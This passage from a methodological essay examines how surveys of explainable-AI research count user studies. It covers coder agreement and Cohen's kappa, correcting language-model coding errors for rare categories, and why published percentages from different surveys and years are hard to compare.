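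When a paper compares its explanations with labels that people made, the two teams agree that there was no user study. Nauta and colleagues still record a quantitative evaluation of coherence, while Suh and colleagues, who use only two scores, give the paper the same score as one with no test at all. These papers are harder to code when people were recruited specially to make the labels. Suppose the bank pays ten analysts to mark the suspicious features of 200 transfers and then compares their marks with the lists in the explanations. A coder in a hurry might see "ten fraud analysts" and record an application-grounded study. But the analysts never saw an explanation, so this isn't a user study under either team's rules. A good coding scheme would state that participants in a user study must see or use the explanations.

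Conference papers have strict page limits, so authors often move secondary experiments to an appendix. Nauta and colleagues read only the main texts, so their 22% is the share of papers with a user study in the main text. They don't estimate how many studies they missed. If, hypothetically, 5% of the roughly 243 papers without a recorded user study had one in an appendix, that would add 12 papers and raise the share from 22% to 26%. Suh and colleagues give a paper a 1 if its authors ran any experiment with people to test the method, and they mention no exception for appendices. But their search would probably miss many papers with a user study only in the appendix, because it required a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract.

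Leaving out appendices makes the percentage depend on page limits. A journal that gives authors more room could show a higher share of user studies even if its authors ran no more of them. Leaving them out is still a reasonable way to save time, and authors who put a study in an appendix arguably don't regard it as important evidence.

The hardest paper to code is one in which three of its authors rate 50 explanations from 1 to 5. Nauta and colleagues list users' ratings of explanations among their quantitative methods for user studies, and they neither set a minimum number of participants nor exclude a paper's own authors. But they also describe anecdotal evidence as resting on the researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is, which fits the three co-authors' ratings too. Two careful coders could therefore classify the paper differently and each cite a passage in support.

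Suh and colleagues accepted evaluations with two or three domain experts, though they were unhappy with the quality of much of what they accepted. Of their 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants and 3 gave only an approximate one. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise or relationship to the authors, so it is unclear how many papers rely on ratings by colleagues or friends. Some studies asked participants little more than whether the explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to choose between the new method and an obviously worse one, such as a text with grammatical errors.

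It seems best to code ratings by a paper's own authors as anecdotal evidence, however many examples they rate. Authors know what their method is supposed to show and have an interest in its success. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that evaluation by a system's developers is prone to confirmation bias. Ratings by experts who helped build a method pose a similar problem. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood the method.

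For all four cases, it helps if coders write down simple facts before they choose a category: how many people took part, who they were, whether they saw the explanations, what they did with them, and where in the paper the study appears. Another team could then apply its own rules to the same notes. If the coders recorded only a 0 or 1, that team couldn't tell whether a study involved 200 radiologists or three co-authors.

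### Measuring whether coders agree

Some papers are hard to classify, so readers need to know how often two coders would give the same paper the same code. Nauta and colleagues' coders all had a background in machine learning and an interest in XAI. They each read papers alone and often discussed doubtful cases. For 81 papers, a second person repeated the decision to include or exclude, and the two agreed on 68 (84%, Cohen's kappa 0.625). The first reader had been unsure about most of the 81, so agreement on ordinary papers was probably higher.

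Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for the fact that two people will sometimes give the same answer by luck. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each coder kept to their usual proportion of yes and no answers but handed them out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As an example, suppose two coders read the same 100 papers and decide whether each has a user study with domain experts. These numbers are invented:

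| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The coders agree on 2 + 92 = 94 papers, so the observed agreement is 0.94, which looks excellent. Now for the expected agreement. Each coder says yes to 5% of papers and no to 95%. If they did so at random, both would say yes to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the papers and no to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which makes 0.905 together. So

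kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Random coders would disagree on 9.5% of the papers. These two coders read the papers and still disagree on 6%, about 63% as often, which is not much of an improvement over chance.

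The problem arises because the category is rare. A coder who answered no for every paper without reading any would agree with coder A on 95 of the 100 papers, one more than coder B, who read them all. That coder's kappa would be 0, as it should be for answers that don't depend on the papers. If half of the papers had expert studies instead, and the coders agreed on yes for 47, agreed on no for 47 and disagreed on six, the observed agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

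Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the effect in real data. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and judged from each left eye whether the dog should be used for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. Both specialists passed 52 of the dogs, and both rejected only one. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that about half of the eyes fell into each category, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

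This also means that kappas from different surveys aren't directly comparable. A survey's kappa may be lower because its coders were less careful or because the category was rarer. Kowalska and colleagues add that the usual verbal labels for ranges of kappa are somewhat arbitrary. Nauta and colleagues use one of these labels when they call their 0.625 "substantial". Kappa also has several versions. One assumes that random coders would toss a fair coin, and it gives 0.88 for the invented table above, which hides the problem entirely. Authors should therefore name the version they used and, better still, print the table.

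Positive agreement, which uses only the yes answers, is a useful companion figure. It is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the sum of both coders' yeses, here 2 × 2 / (5 + 5) = 40%. It may be the most informative figure for a survey that counts expert studies. Both coders in the example would report a share of 5%, but they have only two papers in common. Counting only the papers that both marked yes gives 2%, and counting every paper that either marked yes gives 8%.

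Nauta and colleagues' 5% could be just as unreliable, because nobody has measured agreement on it. They report a kappa of 0.625 for deciding which papers belong in the survey, but no agreement figure for the codes that produced the 33%, the 58% and the 22%. Their first author went through the evaluation codes of all the included papers a second time, which probably made the coding more consistent but doesn't show whether another reader would have made the same decisions. The 5% is the result most sensitive to coding differences. If a second coder moved eight papers out of the expert category, it would be cut in half, whereas moving eight papers out of the quantitative category would only lower the 58% to 55%.

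Suh and colleagues had a stronger design, because three people scored every paper. They must have had the individual scores, but they publish no agreement statistic. According to Vanbelle and colleagues, the usual approach with three coders is to average the agreement across all pairs. Kappa would have been easy to interpret here, because 54% of the papers that Suh and colleagues kept scored 1, and kappa works best near an even split.

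High agreement between coders would not prove that their codes are right. If a paper reports its user study in an appendix, two coders who skip appendices will both wrongly record that the paper has no user study.

Checking the 5% figure would not take much work. A second coder could read the 69 or so papers with user studies and decide for each whether the participants were domain experts. Papers with experts make up 23% of that group, so kappa would be much less distorted than it is for a 5% category. A random sample of 81 of the 312 papers would contain only about four with domain experts, too few to learn anything from. To find user studies that the original coders overlooked, the second coder would also have to read a random sample of the other 243 papers, this time with their appendices.

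## Coding papers with a language model

A team that codes by hand can usually read only a few hundred papers, and only once. A language model can answer the same questions about every paper at a conference for a few dollars, and the team can rerun it whenever the questions change. But someone still has to measure how often the model is wrong, and even a low error rate can badly distort the count of something as rare as a user study.

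### Twenty questions about 617 papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They then used a language model to pick out the papers that primarily claim to study the explainability of machine-learning models, which left 617. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, although the ICLR papers in their table come from the 2024 and 2025 conferences.

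Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then answered 20 true-or-false questions about each paper. Nearly all the questions are about what the paper claims, such as whether it claims "to conduct a user study with real humans" to evaluate the benefits of interpretability. According to Gemini's answers, 77% of the papers propose a new method as their main contribution, 56% claim to test faithfulness, 17% claim to propose a new evaluation metric, 11% claim to run a user study, and 4% claim to run a simulated one, in which software replaces the participants.

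The share with a user study barely differs between the three machine-learning conferences. As a check, Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the exercise for two neighbouring conferences, CVPR 2025 (computer vision) and ACL 2025 (language), and found shares almost twice as high:

| Conference | Papers | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 114 | 13 | 11.4% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 126 | 14 | 11.1% |
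| ICML 2023 | 38 | 4 | 10.5% |
| ICML 2024 | 81 | 7 | 8.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 10 | 10.9% |
| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 18 | 11.0% |
| CVPR 2025 | 26 | 5 | 19.2% |
| ACL 2025 | 56 | 11 | 19.6% |

Only the shares in this table are published. The numbers of papers can be worked out from them, because each share must be a whole number of papers divided by the size of the set. For NeurIPS 2023, the share of 0.1140 is 13 out of 114 papers, and a set size of 114 also fits nearly all the other shares in that column. The six machine-learning sets add up to 614 papers, close to the stated 617, and contain 66 user studies.

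For the other two conferences, the published fractions don't match the stated number of papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that they analysed 79 CVPR papers and 108 ACL papers, but no whole number out of 79 gives 0.192 and none out of 108 gives 0.196. For 18 of the 20 questions, the fractions fit 26 CVPR papers and 56 ACL papers. A set of 78 CVPR papers would also fit, but only if every count happened to be a multiple of three. The fractions for the other two questions, on whether a paper is about post-hoc explanations or models that are interpretable by construction, fit 47 CVPR papers and 77 ACL papers. Perhaps they applied most of the questions only to papers that had passed a further filter, but they don't mention one in their published method.

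The CVPR and ACL shares are therefore based on 5 and 11 user studies. Together, the two conferences have 16 user studies in 82 papers, or 19.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 29%. If Gemini's answers are right, user studies are probably more common at these two conferences than at the other three, but it is unclear by how much.

### What 25 checks can show

To check Gemini's accuracy, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 random paper-question pairs and answered each question by hand. Their answers matched Gemini's on 22 of the 25 (88%). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 70% to 96%.

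The lower part of that range would be a weak result, because always giving the more common answer to each question would be correct about 78% of the time if Gemini's percentages are roughly right. Gemini very probably did better than that, but 25 checks are too few to establish it.

We can also learn almost nothing from the check about any single question, because 25 pairs spread over 20 questions is only about one pair per question. There is a 28% chance that none of the 25 concerned user studies, and only about a one in eight chance that the check included one of the 66 papers that Gemini marked as having a user study. The check also did not cover the earlier step in which a model decided which papers belonged in the survey.

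### How false positives inflate a rare category

Two error rates matter for a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of papers with a user study that the model marks as having one. Specificity is the share of papers without a user study that it marks as having none. The share the model reports mixes correct marks with false ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

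Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for counts made by language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with newer alternatives.

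Nobody has measured Gemini's sensitivity and specificity on the user-study question, so the error rates below are invented. The observed share is 10.6% (about 65 of 614 papers), the published average over the six machine-learning sets.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Wrongly marked papers among the 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 10.8% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.6% | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 61 |
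| 0.70 | 0.99 | 13.9% | 5 |

In the second row, 40 papers have a user study, and the model correctly marks 36 of them. It also wrongly marks 5% of the 574 papers without one, or 29 papers. Nearly half of the marked papers are therefore mistakes, even though the model classifies about 95% of all the papers correctly. So a hand check could find 95% agreement when the true share of papers with a user study is 6.6%, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found lower agreement than that.

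The error is limited, because if specificity were below 89.4%, the false marks alone would exceed 10.6%. But the remaining range is wide, and Lee and colleagues show that the error usually makes rare categories look more common than they are. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the model overstates the share of papers in any category that covers less than a third of them.

A language model can produce many false positives when it codes papers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. GPT-4o assigned each paper to one of five levels, according to how heavily the paper relies on these steps as a faithful account of what the model computes, and put 21.7% of the papers in the top two levels. The team also classified 100 random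 papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had put 10 of these papers in the top two levels when the human annotator had not. If that rate holds for all 1,000 papers, about 100 of the 217 are false positives, which leaves roughly 12% in the top two levels, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed.

Barez and colleagues report 80% agreement in this check, but they count two labels as agreeing if they are at most one level apart. If the annotator puts a paper at the middle level and GPT-4o puts it one level higher, that counts as agreement, even though the difference changes the 21.7% figure. Most of the disagreements involved papers that use written reasoning inside their method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that it explains anything. The annotator gave such papers the lowest level. But the prompt lists "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" among the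 examples of the second-highest level, so GPT-4o may have followed the written rules more closely than the annotator did, and the problem may lie in the rules.

Correcting a count for a model's errors requires estimates of its error rates, which are themselves uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a model to judge which of 65,704 pairs of items from the reviews were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. Because the specificity estimate is based on only three errors, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. For a category with an observed share of 10.6%, correcting for a 1% rate would change the count only slightly, while correcting for a 9% rate would remove most of it. To account for this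 uncertainty, the study resampled the papers and drew new values for both error rates each time it recalculated the corrected share.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting confidence interval. For a rare category, almost all of the uncertainty due to the hand check comes from specificity. Suppose a team got the error rates in the second row of the table by hand-checking 30 papers with a user study and 100 without. Specificity then contributes about 30 times as much to the variance as sensitivity, and the corrected share is 6.6%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. Checking more papers without a user study would narrow the interval most.

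Comparisons between conferences are riskier still, because the model may make different mistakes on different kinds of papers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a model's error rates on one group are used to correct results for another. In an experiment where language models graded other models' exam answers, this shortcut produced a confident result in the wrong direction. ACL papers often include human ratings of generated text, which Gemini could mistake for a user study of explanations. If specificity were 99% at the machine-learning conferences but 90% at CVPR and ACL, with a sensitivity of 90% for both groups, the true shares would be about 11% and 12%, and the apparent doubling would mostly disappear.

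For a survey of this size, reading every paper that the model marked is a more direct remedy than the formula. In an invented example, a team reads the 66 marked papers and finds that 45 have a user study. It then reads a random 150 of the 548 unmarked papers and finds three more, or 2%, which suggests about 11 among all the unmarked ones. The corrected total is 56 of 614, or 9.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. The team has read 216 papers, about a third of the set, and the only sampling uncertainty left is in how many studies the model missed.

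### Claims are easier to code than evidence

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked Gemini about the papers' claims because they doubt that a language model can tell whether a method truly explains a black-box model, or whether a test measures faithfulness in a meaningful way. They trust it with the easier task of recognising that a paper claims these things. The percentages therefore describe what authors write about their work, which may be more flattering than what they did.

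If the bank's data scientists compared their lists with features that analysts had marked as suspicious and called this a test of faithfulness, their paper would count toward the 56%, although the comparison only measures plausibility. If three co-authors rated some lists and called this a user study, the paper would count toward the 11%. Nauta and colleagues sorted tests by what they measure, so their percentage can differ from Gemini's for the same label.

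The most misleading figure is probably the 76% of papers that, in the survey's main text, "demonstrate or discuss a concrete downstream impact of explainability". Gemini was asked whether each paper claims to show such an impact in experiments, with debugging a model, improving its performance and identifying spurious correlations given as examples. A reader could easily mistake the figure for the share of methods that helped someone. The bank's scientists would qualify if they noticed from their lists that the fraud model relied on branch codes, retrained it and reported higher accuracy, even if no analyst ever saw a list.

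The published fractions imply that 464 of the 614 papers (76%) claim a downstream impact and 66 claim a user study. At least 398 papers (65%) therefore claim an impact but no user study. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a researcher who wants to repair a model may not need any other user. But the 76% figure is not evidence that explanations work for their intended users, and Moshkovitz and colleagues don't treat it as such. They argue in the same paper that explanations rarely influence real workflows, based partly on a separate survey of 34 practitioners.

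### Coding claims one by one

Another design is to code a claim and the evidence for it separately, then compare the two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, did this in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 mechanistic interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method rather than at random.

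They rated both the method and the wording of each claim on a three-step ladder. Evidence on the lowest rung shows a correlation, for example that a simple classifier can predict a sentence's sentiment from a network's internal values. The middle rung requires an intervention, such as replacing some of those values and watching the output change. The top rung covers claims about what would have happened otherwise, including claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. In the sentiment example, the claim that sentiment "is decodable" from the network matches the evidence, but the claim that the network "encodes" sentiment goes on the top rung, which leaves a gap of two rungs.

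Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, extracted and rated the claims under human supervision. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 99 of the 185 claims that could have a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). Most of these gaps were one rung, and 23 were two. When Joshi and colleagues applied a more lenient rule that accepted conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47%.

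Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that suits several coders and ordered categories), was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. The team had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, which the ratings of the wording did not meet. All seven models chose the same rung for the wording of only 34% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, a variation that using only one model would have hidden.

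The same model gave different results when the procedure changed. In the replication, Opus 4.5 worked from a fixed prompt for each claim and found gaps in 41.9% of them, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in the supervised sessions. A survey should therefore describe the whole procedure, not just the model.

Joshi and colleagues point out that the models may also share biases, because they all learned from overlapping text, including papers in this field. When 43 claims were checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Most corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, and two concerned the method.

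The rules are also open to dispute. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only correlational evidence. Under the checklist, the sentiment study would have no gap. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". They also rated hedged claims, such as "may encode", as if they were unhedged.

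They warn against citing the result as evidence that findings in mechanistic interpretability are untrustworthy. It measures how easily a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports, not what the authors intended or whether their experiments are sound. The safest summary is that roughly half of the claims in this sample can be read as stronger than the evidence supports, and that this share depends heavily on who codes the claims and by which rules.

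The same design would suit user studies. For the bank's paper, a coder could record a claimed benefit to fraud analysts and, as the only evidence, a deletion test. Records like this would show how often authors claim a benefit to users without testing for it, which the separate figures of 76% and 11% can't show.

### How to check a model's codes

Many people who use language models for reviews do report some evaluation. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, examined 888 papers on automating literature reviews and found that, since 2023, 9.3% of those using language models reported none, compared with 38% of those using ready-made software products. They propose a 16-item reporting checklist and ask for stricter checks wherever a model's output can change which papers a review includes or what it concludes. Both apply to a counting survey. For one that counts user studies, the following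 procedure would cover the main risks:

1. Ask what the authors did, and settle the hard cases in the question itself. "Did people other than the authors see or use the explanations?" is better than "Does the paper claim a user study?"
2. Require a word-for-word quotation for every "yes", as Barez and colleagues did in their prompt, and let a program confirm that the quotation appears in the paper. This catches invented evidence, but a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the answer.
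3. Try out the prompt on a small set of papers and then fix it, together with the model version, the settings and the parts of each paper that the model receives. If the prompt changes after the check, draw new papers and check again.
4. Check the filter as well as the codes. Read a random sample of the papers that the model rejected as off topic, because wrong rejections change the denominator.
5. Have two people code papers without seeing the model's answers. For a rare category, they should read every paper that the model marked and a random sample of at least 100 to 200 that it did not.
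6. Run a second model on the whole set and read the papers on which the two disagree. This is cheap: in the audit by Joshi and colleagues, rating all 186 claims cost an estimated $88 with Opus 4.5 and $1 with Gemini 3 Flash. Keep these papers out of the random sample, since they are harder than average and would make the model look worse than it is.
7. For each question, publish the number of correct and incorrect "yes" and "no" answers, and give the corrected share with its confidence interval beside the raw one. Before comparing conferences or years, measure the errors separately in each.
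8. In the published row for each paper, include the model's answer, the quotation and any human code.

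## Comparing counts from different years

People who quote these surveys often want to know whether researchers test their explanations more than they used to. The published percentages make little sense when lined up by year.

Later papers still quote four surveys from the field's early years. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) scored the reading list of a workshop. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020, first published in a journal in 2017) covered software that gives advice. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) surveyed explainable AI in general. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) covered robots and software agents that explain their own behaviour.

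| Survey | Denominator | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 articles from a reading list | 29% | evaluation with data on human behaviour |
| Nunes and Jannach | 190 papers on advice-giving systems | 21% | any evaluation beyond a toy example |
| Adadi and Berrada | 381 XAI papers | 5% | unclear, because later papers describe it differently |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 papers on agents and robots | 68% | a user study (59%) or computed measures (9%) |

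In order of publication, these figures drop sharply in 2018 and recover within a year. This is much more likely to be because the four teams counted different things in different kinds of papers than because researchers almost stopped evaluating their explanations.

### What the early surveys counted

Miller and colleagues used a reading list of 23 articles that people had suggested as related work when asked by the organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The list did not consist of the workshop's own papers. Miller and colleagues set aside one article on cognitive science and five they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17, three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Four of the other 14 based their evaluation on data from studies of human behaviour, which is 29% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 55%). The list wasn't a random sample, since people had presumably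 suggested articles they thought important, and Miller and colleagues call the survey "merely illustrative". They scored a paper 0 if it had only computed metrics, although they accept such metrics as a valid form of evaluation, especially early in a method's development.

Nunes and Jannach searched four databases in August 2016 for papers on expert systems, recommender systems and other software that advises people. They kept papers on systems that explain a particular decision to the person who has to make it, and left out visualisations meant for data scientists. Only about a quarter of the systems used machine learning. Most relied on rules or other stored knowledge, as medical expert systems did in the 1980s.

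Their 21% is the share of papers on a new technique or tool that evaluated its explanations by any means other than working through a toy example. This definition is broad enough to include three studies that measured computing speed, which Nauta and colleagues would not count as a test of explanations. A little over half of the evaluations were user studies, or about 22 of the 190 papers. That is 12%, which is the figure to compare with other surveys' shares of user studies.

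The 5% from Adadi and Berrada is harder to interpret because later papers describe it differently. Nauta and colleagues describe it as the share of papers that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. According to *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)*, it is the share that conducted an empirical evaluation. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) describes it as the share that "explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation" of XAI methods. A paper can test its own method without focusing on evaluation, so if Stefanowski's description is right, the share of papers that ran some test could be much higher than 5%.

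His version also fits the other surveys better. Nunes and Jannach separately classified papers whose main contribution is an evaluation, and found 22 among 217 studies, or 10%. By contrast, 36% of the technique and tool papers they reviewed from the 2010s included some evaluation. Adadi and Berrada's abstract doesn't mention the 5%, so it isn't safe to cite that figure as the share of XAI papers that evaluate their explanations without first checking how the full paper defines it.

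Anjomshoae and colleagues found a user study in 59% of the papers they reviewed, a far higher share than in any survey of machine-learning papers. Their subject probably explains most of the difference. They included only papers in which a robot or agent communicates an explanation explicitly, such as in words or with coloured lights, and many of these papers come from research on how people work with robots. They excluded research on interpreting machine-learning models, so their papers can have little overlap with those reviewed by Nauta and colleagues.

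These results have also changed in retelling. *An Overview* reports that 59% conducted "only an informal user study" and 9% performed "thorough evaluations with well-defined metrics". Anjomshoae and colleagues don't describe either group in those terms, though they do complain that many user studies involved relatively simple scenarios. The 9% used computed measures devised for the problem at hand, and Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that these researchers may have lacked the time or the participants for a user study. *An Overview* thus presents what may have been a fallback as the most rigorous option.

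### Trends within a single survey

A trend is easier to trust when one team has applied the same rules to every year. Nunes and Jannach split their results by decade. The numbers of papers below follow from their published counts and percentages:

| Decade | Techniques evaluated | Tools evaluated | All evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| 1990s | 5 of 23 (22%) | 3 of 39 (8%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |
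| 2000s | 11 of 22 (50%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 2010s | 19 of 41 (46%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 20 of 56 (36%) |

Evaluation became much more common between the 1980s and the 2000s. Nunes and Jannach suggest that the field probably had lower methodological standards when expert systems were popular.

The later rise from 30% to 36%, by contrast, came from a change in the mix of papers. The share evaluated fell slightly for techniques and barely changed for tools, but tools, which researchers hardly ever evaluated, made up a smaller part of the later papers. With the same mix of techniques and tools as in the 2000s, the total for the 2010s would have been 28%. A total can therefore rise or fall even when researchers doing each kind of work test about as often as before.

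Nauta and colleagues cite the 21% and conclude from their own higher figures that evaluation has become more extensive, though they add that their choice of conferences may have contributed. The 21% is a poor baseline because it averages over four decades and includes tools. It is fairer to compare the 46% of techniques evaluated in the 2010s with the 67% of Nauta and colleagues' papers that offered more than anecdotal evidence. These figures still suggest an increase, but the two surveys cover different kinds of systems.

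The survey's yearly figures are better evidence of change over time. They cover 2016 to 2020, leaving out 2014 and 2015 because those years had only five and three papers. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly, and the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

These results also suggest that papers offering more than examples did so mainly with computed metrics. Every paper has only anecdotal evidence, includes a user study, or has some other support without participants. If the share with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with user studies stayed the same, the share with other support must have grown.

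The yearly samples are small, however. The five years contain 304 papers that introduce a method, an average of 61 a year, and the early years had fewer because the field was growing. Suppose that 6 of 30 papers from 2016 have a user study, and 24 of 120 from 2020 do. Both shares are 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for 2016 runs from about 10% to 37%. The estimated change is zero, plus or minus 16 percentage points, so a real increase from 14% to 24% could easily look like no change.

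Combining years narrows the margin of error. If 110 of the 304 papers came from 2016 to 2018 and 194 from 2019 and 2020 (an invented split), the margin of error for the change in the user-study share between the two periods would be about 9 percentage points. "Roughly constant" is a fair description of that share, but the data can't exclude a moderate rise or fall.

In the example with 30 and 120 papers, the number of user studies rises from 6 to 24 a year, but a new paper is no more likely to include one because the share stays at 20%. Peters and Carman's yearly totals also rise, but they don't show whether the share changed.

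The yearly shares also omit papers that only apply or evaluate existing methods. Nauta and colleagues found one such paper from 2017, three from 2018, 16 from 2019 and 29 from 2020, which they take as a possible sign that the field is maturing. If researchers increasingly tested explanations on people in such papers, the share among papers with new methods would not show it.

### Why 20% and 11% do not prove a fall

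Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of papers from 2023 to 2025, about half the earlier 20%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Nauta and colleagues found 22% over their whole period, and with 312 papers in one survey and 614 in the other, the difference is 11 points, plus or minus about 5. But the surveys differ in much more than their dates, so the gap may not mean that researchers became less likely to test with people.

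The choice of conferences probably affects the comparison most. Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11% comes only from papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Those three conferences supplied 119 of the 361 papers in Nauta and colleagues' collection, and the rest came from nine others, including CVPR and ACL. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same method to CVPR and ACL papers from 2025, the share was about 19.5%.

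One can estimate what the recent figure would be with the older mix of conferences. If the three machine-learning conferences make up a third of the papers, at 11%, and all the others have a share of 19.5%, the total is

1/3 × 11% + 2/3 × 19.5% ≈ 17%.

That closes about half of the gap. The estimate is rough because it uses 82 papers from two conferences to represent nine conferences. The 95% confidence interval for those papers runs from 12% to 29%, so the adjusted total could be anywhere from about 12% to 23%, and at the upper end there would be no fall.

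Nauta and colleagues also searched titles, while Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts. An author who puts "interpretable" in the title probably cares more about explanations than one who mentions it in the abstract as a side benefit, and may be more willing to recruit participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only papers primarily about explainability. But their four search words don't include "explanation" or "explaining", which the earlier title search would find, so they would miss an abstract that promises "explanations for doctors" without calling anything explainable or interpretable. Neither survey shows how much these differences affect the share.

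Another difference is that Nauta and colleagues calculated their share only from papers that introduce a method. In the later survey, about 77% of the papers propose a new method as their main contribution. If all 66 user studies were in those papers, the share among them would be 14%, and it would be lower if some were in papers that analyse existing methods.

People coded the earlier papers and Gemini coded the later ones. Their error rates are unknown, so the true recent share could be higher or lower than 11%. The human coders also ignored appendices.

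The field's topics also changed between the surveys. Mechanistic interpretability was only getting started in 2020, and the later survey includes a good deal of it. Leaving it out would raise the later share to 13.6% at most, so this change can't explain the whole gap. Any part of the fall that it does explain would be real, but would come from more of the field studying how models work, not from less care among people who build explanations for doctors or fraud analysts.

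Neither survey shows a fall within its own period. In the earlier survey, the share is roughly flat from 2016 to 2020. In the later one, it is 11.2% for the 2023 conferences combined, 10.4% for those of 2024, and 11.0% for ICLR 2025. If the share did halve, it must have done so mostly between 2020 and 2023, which is also where the counting method changes. That is possible, but the figures would look the same if only the method had changed.

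### A recount with the same conferences

A good first check would be to recount only the papers Nauta and colleagues surveyed from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their online list of all 312 papers has labels for properties such as the type of data and explanation. If the evaluation codes are also available, the recount only requires filtering the list. Otherwise, the relevant papers would have to be read again.

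The three conferences contributed 66, 35 and 18 papers to the full collection of 361. If the usual proportion of these introduced a method, about 103 would be left for the recount. Here are three possible results:

| Papers with a user study | Share | 95% confidence interval | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 103 | 20% | 14% to 29% | the mix of conferences does not explain the gap |
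| 15 of 103 | 15% | 9% to 23% | unclear |
| 11 of 103 | 11% | 6% to 18% | no sign of a fall at these conferences |

A result of 20% would not prove that researchers test less often than before, because the searches and coders would still differ. Someone could remove the difference in coders by asking Gemini the same question about the 312 older papers. Comparing its answers with the human codes would also provide the missing estimates of its error rates, at little cost. A person would need to read the papers where Gemini and the human coders disagree, since either could be wrong.

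The remaining step is to repeat the old title search for the three conferences in 2023 to 2025, keep only papers that introduce a method, and code them by the old rules. Extending the search to 2021 and 2022 would fill the gap between the surveys. Reporting mechanistic interpretability separately would show whether a lower total came from a change in testing or in subject.

The best-supported trend so far is that papers introducing a method at the twelve conferences became less likely to rely on examples alone between 2016 and 2020. The evidence is one team's consistent count, and the increase that Nunes and Jannach found over earlier decades is consistent with it. The share of papers with user studies appears to have stayed the same during those five years, but this is less certain because the samples are too small to rule out a change of several percentage points. The number of user studies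 has clearly grown with the field, but whether their share has fallen since 2020 is unknown.

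## Counting within one field of application or type of method

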